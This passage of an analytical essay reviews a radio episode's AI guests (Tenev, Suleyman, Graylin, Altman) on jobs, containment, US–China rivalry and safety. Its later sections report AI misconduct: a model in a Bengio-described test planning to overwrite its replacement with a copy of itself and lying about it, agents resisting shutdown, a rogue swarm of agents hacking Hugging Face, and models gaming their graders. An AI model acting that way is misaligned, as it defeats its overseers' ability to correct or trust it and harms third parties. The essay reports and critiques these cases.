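The evidence for Riparbelli's "equalizer" claim is weaker. In Sierra Leone the stronger students gained most, which widens gaps within a class even if it narrows the gap between countries. Justin Reich, an education researcher at MIT, expects a similar pattern elsewhere. In the Ryan Institute on Complexity's *Why AI Might Not Change Education Much at All* (2026), he drew on a century of classroom technology, from filmstrips to smartphones, and on interviews with 120 teachers and students. He found that new tools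 usually bring modest gains and that affluent schools tend to get most of them.

### Jobs, or something to live on

Tenev's role in the episode was to describe the future of work. His TED Talk, *AI is coming for your job. Now what?* (2026), was released as a podcast shortly before the episode. According to TED's summary, the talk looks at what happens when most of today's jobs disappear. Tenev is optimistic about this, and told Fox Business in *AI won't kill your job, but it will change what 'real work' means* that AI would bring an explosion of new jobs and "new job families". He compared today's fears to early doubts about digital jobs.

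He has also forecast a quite different future, reported in Fortune's *Robinhood CEO Vlad Tenev says investing for a living could replace labor* (2025). The two forecasts can both come true, for instance if new kinds of work appear first and run out later, but a worker would prepare for the first by retraining and for the second by buying shares. The second forecast is very convenient for Tenev, because Robinhood makes money when ordinary people trade.

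Call centres are a good place to look for AI's first effects on jobs, because chatbots can already do much of the work. Revelio Labs (2026), a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that employment was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. The fall began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, although that doesn't prove the chatbots caused it. The occupation is also far from disappearing. In the Philippines, the industry's own association says that contact centres and similar firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025 (*The Straits Times*, 2026).

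In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the people who left moved to other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. This fits Tenev's argument less well, because these are old job families. New ones may take longer to appear, as they did with the internet, but call-centre workers need an income in the meantime.

Tenev's investing forecast has some support in the US national accounts, which show income shifting from wages to owners. Employee pay and benefits came to 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, the *International Business Times* reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). If that holds, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which workers received less than half. AI is only one possible cause, and the figure covers everyone from cleaners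 to chief executives. The richest tenth of American households own the great majority of the country's shares, so most people who lose a job to AI would have very little to live on as investors.

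## Catastrophe, war and control: Suleyman, Graylin and Altman

Alvin Wang Graylin thinks AI will most likely lead to a society in which a few people own the machines and everyone else has little to live on. This is the milder of two disasters he described to Zomorodi in December 2025; the other is nuclear war. Mustafa Suleyman, a year earlier, and Sam Altman, in the same episode as Graylin, worried more about what AI might do unsupervised or help criminals do. All three want AI development to continue. To keep it safe, Suleyman relies mainly on the engineers who build it, Graylin on governments, and Altman on what companies learn from their users.

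### Suleyman and containment

NPR's *What one founder's past says about AI's future* (2024) presents the December hour as Suleyman's life story, from founding a youth hotline to running AI at Microsoft. That story makes sense of NPR's correction about DeepMind. In his TED Talk that April, Suleyman (2024) recalled that when the company began in 2010, researchers insisted they only did machine learning, and anyone who mentioned AGI got "seriously strange looks".

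His book *The Coming Wave* is about what he calls the containment problem. To contain a technology, people must be able to monitor it, limit it and if necessary shut it down. This is hard because useful inventions have nearly always become cheaper and spread. He expects AI and synthetic biology, the two technologies he discussed on the podcast Hidden Forces (2023), to do the same.

In the talk, he proposed thinking of AI as a new digital species, because the word "tool" suggests something entirely under human control. When Chris Anderson asked what kept him up at night, Suleyman urged great caution about autonomy and about recursive self-improvement, in which a model rewrites its own code with nobody in control of the changes. He thought it would be five to ten years before anyone had to confront that. His estimate now looks too long, since AI already does a growing share of the leading laboratories'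 research, although people still supervise it.

Anderson pointed out that a digital species could copy itself in nanoseconds, and asked whether a problem could unfold within an hour. Suleyman said there was no evidence for that. He thought developers should never build in self-replication, and that it was very unlikely to emerge by accident. He said it would happen if engineers designed it in or didn't try hard enough to prevent it.

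The second half of that answer undermines the first, because if engineers have to work to keep a capability out, it can presumably appear without anyone wanting it. Engineers train a modern model rather than writing its abilities line by line, and a model that learns to manage files and servers has learned most of what it needs to copy itself.

Suleyman's remedy also requires every serious developer to stop at the same point. His book proposes outside audits and international treaties for this, but on stage he didn't say who would stop a rival that went ahead.

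### Graylin's three futures

Graylin was born in China during the Cultural Revolution, moved to the United States at nine and has worked in both countries' technology industries for 35 years. Zomorodi interviewed him on the TED stage as well as for the radio, and TED released the stage interview as *3 possible futures for AI*. Graylin names each future after science fiction.

"Elysium" is named after a film in which the rich live on a space station above a ruined Earth. Graylin expects a few trillionaires and no upward mobility, because he thinks industry leaders have already captured governments. In "Mad Max", the race between the United States and China to reach AGI leads to war, perhaps over Taiwan, and then to nuclear war. He thinks the survivors might need centuries to regain today's level of technology. In "Star Trek", the Vulcans give humanity advanced technology and people stop fighting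 over scarce goods. Graylin hopes AI can play the Vulcans' role.

He attributes the war to an idea he says is popular in Washington, that whoever reaches AGI first will use it to build superintelligence and then dominate everyone else. Even if this is false, if each government believes that second place means permanent defeat, each has a reason to attack before the other finishes.

Graylin said he had asked people who talk this way whether China would simply let them win. They told him that China would probably fight back, and that war was inevitable anyway. He didn't name them, so it is hard to know how common the view is among officials. In the version NPR broadcast, he says the race "somehow" escalates into a shooting war, but doesn't explain how.

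### How a CERN for AI would work

CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where countries share the cost of machines that few could afford alone. Graylin wants a similar arrangement for AI, in which governments and companies would link their existing data centres to train large models together, rather than spend trillions of dollars on rival centres. In this kind of federated training, each site usually trains its own copy of the model on some of the data, and the sites regularly combine what their copies have learned.

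Countries would also contribute their languages, science, history and culture to a common pool of data, so that the model didn't learn only one nation's perspective. Everyone would share the results. Zomorodi and Monteleone's (2025) note on Graylin in *A tech strategist's take on why the U.S. and China should work* mentions *Beyond Rivalry*, his policy paper on cooperation between the U.S. and China.

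When Zomorodi asked whether there was any precedent, Graylin offered CERN itself, where the World Wide Web began, and the Montreal Protocol, under which countries stopped making chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. He had also mentioned the International Space Station and the ITER fusion project. The space station is an awkward example because China has never been a partner in it. ITER is a better one because both China and the United States belong to it, though it is many years behind schedule. Under the ozone treaty, manufacturers could switch to substitute chemicals, but a government that gave up a lead in AGI would have nothing to replace it with.

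None of these projects promised its members military dominance. A country could join the shared laboratory and secretly train a more powerful model, so the plan would need inspectors. If the project released its models publicly, people planning a biological attack could also download them. The project could share medicines and research while restricting access to its models, but Graylin didn't make that distinction on air.

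### Zomorodi's doubts and Ruwitch's answers

Graylin also thinks American technology companies exaggerate the Chinese threat. He compared them to arms manufacturers, who have long used fear to win contracts and lenient rules. He believes most of their executives know they are really racing each other.

Zomorodi gave Graylin the usual reply, that the contest is between democracy and authoritarianism. He answered that the White House published an AI Action Plan in 2025 that aimed to make allies depend on American technology, and that three days later China proposed that countries develop AI together and share it. Zomorodi asked why anyone should trust the offer, given China's surveillance of its citizens, treatment of minorities and control of information. Graylin said he wasn't defending everything the Chinese government does, but that its technical approach made sense. His answer largely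 avoids her question about China's motives.

He added that the Chinese models people can download are "unconstrained", unlike the censored versions inside China. This is too generous, since the American company Perplexity had to retrain the downloadable version of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese open model, to remove its censorship in February 2025. The retraining does support his other point, that anyone can alter an open model to suit themselves.

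Zomorodi did better when she asked whether openness was a way for China to expand its influence. Graylin agreed that this was probably part of the intention and compared it to America's use of Hollywood.

She raised the same doubts with John Ruwitch, who had reported from China for years, asking whether the arms race was mostly a story that American executives tell to attract investment and avoid regulation. Ruwitch said it was, to a certain extent, but that there was more to it than business. A venture capitalist had told him that American companies had discussed pausing to agree on some safety rules. Then DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, despite American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and the conversation turned to national security. If this second-hand account is right, fear of China made a pause less likely, whatever the executives' motives.

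Ruwitch was less charitable than Graylin about China's openness. He saw some altruism in it, but also a textbook example of how Beijing builds power. He said cooperation suits an underdog, especially one with fewer data centres, and doubted that China would share its models if it were ahead. He also pointed out that DeepSeek won't give users in China a straight answer about the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989.

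American policy did not always fit the talk of an arms race. The Trump administration had recently decided to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China, which puzzled the experts Ruwitch spoke to. One compared the decision to Manhattan Project scientists handing over the blueprints for the bomb.

Zomorodi had been at an off-the-record conference where economists and former officials warned that Taiwan would inevitably bring the two countries to war. She asked Ruwitch whether this was overblown, given that chip production was spreading. He had just visited TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips and is expanding in Arizona, Japan and Germany. He still considered Taiwan the most likely cause of a war, because Beijing regards the island as part of China. That dispute is decades older than the AI race. Graylin's shared laboratory might remove one reason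 to fight over Taiwan, but Beijing's claim to the island, the main reason, would remain.

Ruwitch was glad Graylin was making his case and thought a small academic committee might grow into something governments could use. But he couldn't see what would make Washington and Beijing cooperate on AI "without a crisis or a near crisis".

### Altman on stage and on the radio

Zomorodi introduced the Altman segment as a "grilling" by Anderson. Altman said that OpenAI wasn't hiding a conscious or self-improving model, but he expected very powerful models that people could misuse. He named new kinds of bioterrorism, cyberattacks, and self-improving models that lead to "some sort of loss of control". OpenAI's preparedness framework sets out the most serious dangers, how to measure them and what to do about them before a release.

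When Anderson pressed him, Altman pointed to the company's safety record. Anderson replied that a record means little when the technology's power is growing exponentially, and that being able to shut things down quickly is what matters. Altman agreed that this was important, but said companies learn to build safe systems by releasing them, getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low", and fixing what goes wrong.

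This works well for faults that users notice and engineers can repair, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice. It works much worse for an attack that kills thousands of people the first time it succeeds. It also requires someone to notice when the stakes are no longer low, and a company with a product to sell has an incentive to recognize that late.

TED's (2025) recording of the interview in Vancouver is tougher than the radio segment, which left out two exchanges. In one, Anderson asked how many people had left OpenAI's safety team and why. Altman didn't know the number and said that there were different views about safety. In the other, Anderson reminded him that he had once told the US Senate that the government should create an agency to license powerful AI. Altman no longer thought that was quite the right policy, having "learned more about how the government works", though he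 still wanted outside testing of very advanced models.

The episode also omits a remark by Altman that bears directly on its question of whether American executives were promoting an arms race. On air, he says that society must embrace AI "with caution, but not fear". On stage, he added that otherwise people who use AI to do better would overtake those who hold back, which is the logic of an arms race.

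Anderson had put that logic to Altman, citing Tristan Harris, a technology industry critic who had spoken at the same conference. Harris argued that AI becomes dangerous because every developer believes the race is inevitable. Altman called the picture of a crazy sprint a caricature and said that companies delay things all the time. Anderson then asked whether he would attend a small summit to agree on safety limits. Altman was more interested in using AI to find out what hundreds of millions of users wanted. That could show a company that its chatbot is too prudish, but few users could judge whether a model makes it easier to build a pathogen.

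The team also left out Anderson's most personal question, which was whether Altman would press a button that would probably give his son an unbelievable life but had a 10 per cent chance of destroying him. Altman said he wouldn't, and that he didn't feel he was doing anything like that in his work.

The edit may not have been meant to protect Altman. The segment had to share an hour with two others, and the team also cut material on artists' rights and ChatGPT's growth. He still conceded on air that OpenAI's tactics had shifted and that some of the criticism of him was probably true.

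### The speakers who warn of losing control

Five well-known critics have given TED Talks about the dangers of AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked on the problem since the early 2000s, expects superintelligence to kill everyone. The cognitive scientist Marcus, in *The urgent risks of runaway AI*, is more worried about what unreliable systems will do to truth and reason. The poker champion Boeree, in *The dark side of competition in AI*, describes "Moloch's trap", in which competitors who each act sensibly produce a result none of them wanted. The other two are Harris and Yoshua Bengio, the world's most-cited computer scientist.

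None of the five appears to have been a guest on an AI episode since 2023. NPR's episode descriptions from October 2023 to August 2024, and from May 2025 through the first months of 2026, don't mention them. Some descriptions list no guests, so a short appearance remains possible. The talks were available, and Marcus and Yudkowsky spoke at the same 2023 TED conference as Yejin Choi, whom the team did invite.

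Boeree's talk would have suited the December 2025 hour especially well, because it explains how companies can race even if all of them would rather slow down. NPR did link to it from its page on the Suleyman hour. Harris appeared in NPR's news coverage instead, when Inskeep (2026) interviewed him in *Expert talks about the Pentagon's use of artificial intelligence*.

Bengio came closest to being heard. Graylin said on air that Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis supported a CERN for AI, and NPR's page for the segment links to Bengio's talk. On stage, Anderson also told Altman about Bengio's warning that things could go badly wrong once AI can act for itself on the internet, but the radio version omits this.

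Bengio's (2025) talk, *The catastrophic risks of AI*, makes the fullest case that we could lose control of AI that the programme could have used. TED released it seven months before the December hour, and it lasts less than fifteen minutes. Bengio argues that the danger comes from agency, the ability to pursue goals independently. Companies want agency because an AI that can plan and act is worth far more than one that only answers questions. But an agent can't reach its goal if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to resist and to hide its resistance. Bengio says models have already learned to deceive, cheat and try to preserve themselves.

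In one experiment he described, testers gave a model files saying that a newer version would replace it. The model planned to overwrite the newer version with a copy of itself, and then lied about it. The testers had strongly urged it to pursue its goal, so the result shows that a model can behave this way but gives little evidence of how often it would. Still, nobody had told it to copy itself or to lie, which is hard to reconcile with Suleyman's view that such behaviour appears only if engineers design it in.

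Bengio's alternative is a system he calls Scientist AI, which has no goals of its own. It builds explanations of the world and estimates how likely a statement is to be true. Developers could use it in a safeguard that estimates, before an agent acts, how likely the action is to cause serious harm, and blocks the action if the risk is too high. The plan depends on those estimates being reliable in situations nobody has seen before. It also requires companies to accept limits on their most valuable products, so it would probably need laws or treaties to back it.

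### What happened in 2026

Of the three dangers on Altman's list, cyberattack was the first to become a practical problem. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of a leap in its hacking ability, so that they could use it to secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group, judged in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

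Altman could fairly call this a version of his own method, since Anthropic learned from a small release before making a large one. But Anthropic evidently thought the stakes were already too high for a general release in April.

OpenAI had a worse experience when a swarm of its agents went rogue during testing and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). Altman's method relies on learning from released products, but these agents did their damage before release. In September he told Axios that progress on safety would probably set the company's pace "from here on", though he didn't want to sound "too doomer". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, went further and predicted agents that no human owns, running in so many places that nobody could unplug them. Suleyman had hoped in 2024 that developers would step back from building such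 agents.

Graylin's hopes came somewhat closer to being met than Ruwitch expected. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this.

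An incident channel could stop a misunderstanding from turning into Graylin's "Mad Max", so it is valuable even if the rivalry continues. It still falls far short of a shared laboratory, and neither government has agreed to pool its chips or models. Ruwitch might add that the talks followed the Mythos scare and the attack on Hugging Face. These could count as the near crisis he had in mind, although it isn't clear that either brought the leaders together.

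Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the training of AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, *Forbes Australia* reported. He worries that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Others in the field put the risk of a takeover much lower. But if he is right about the training, Altman's method has a serious weakness, because a model that has learned to please its graders will get good feedback whether or not it is safe.
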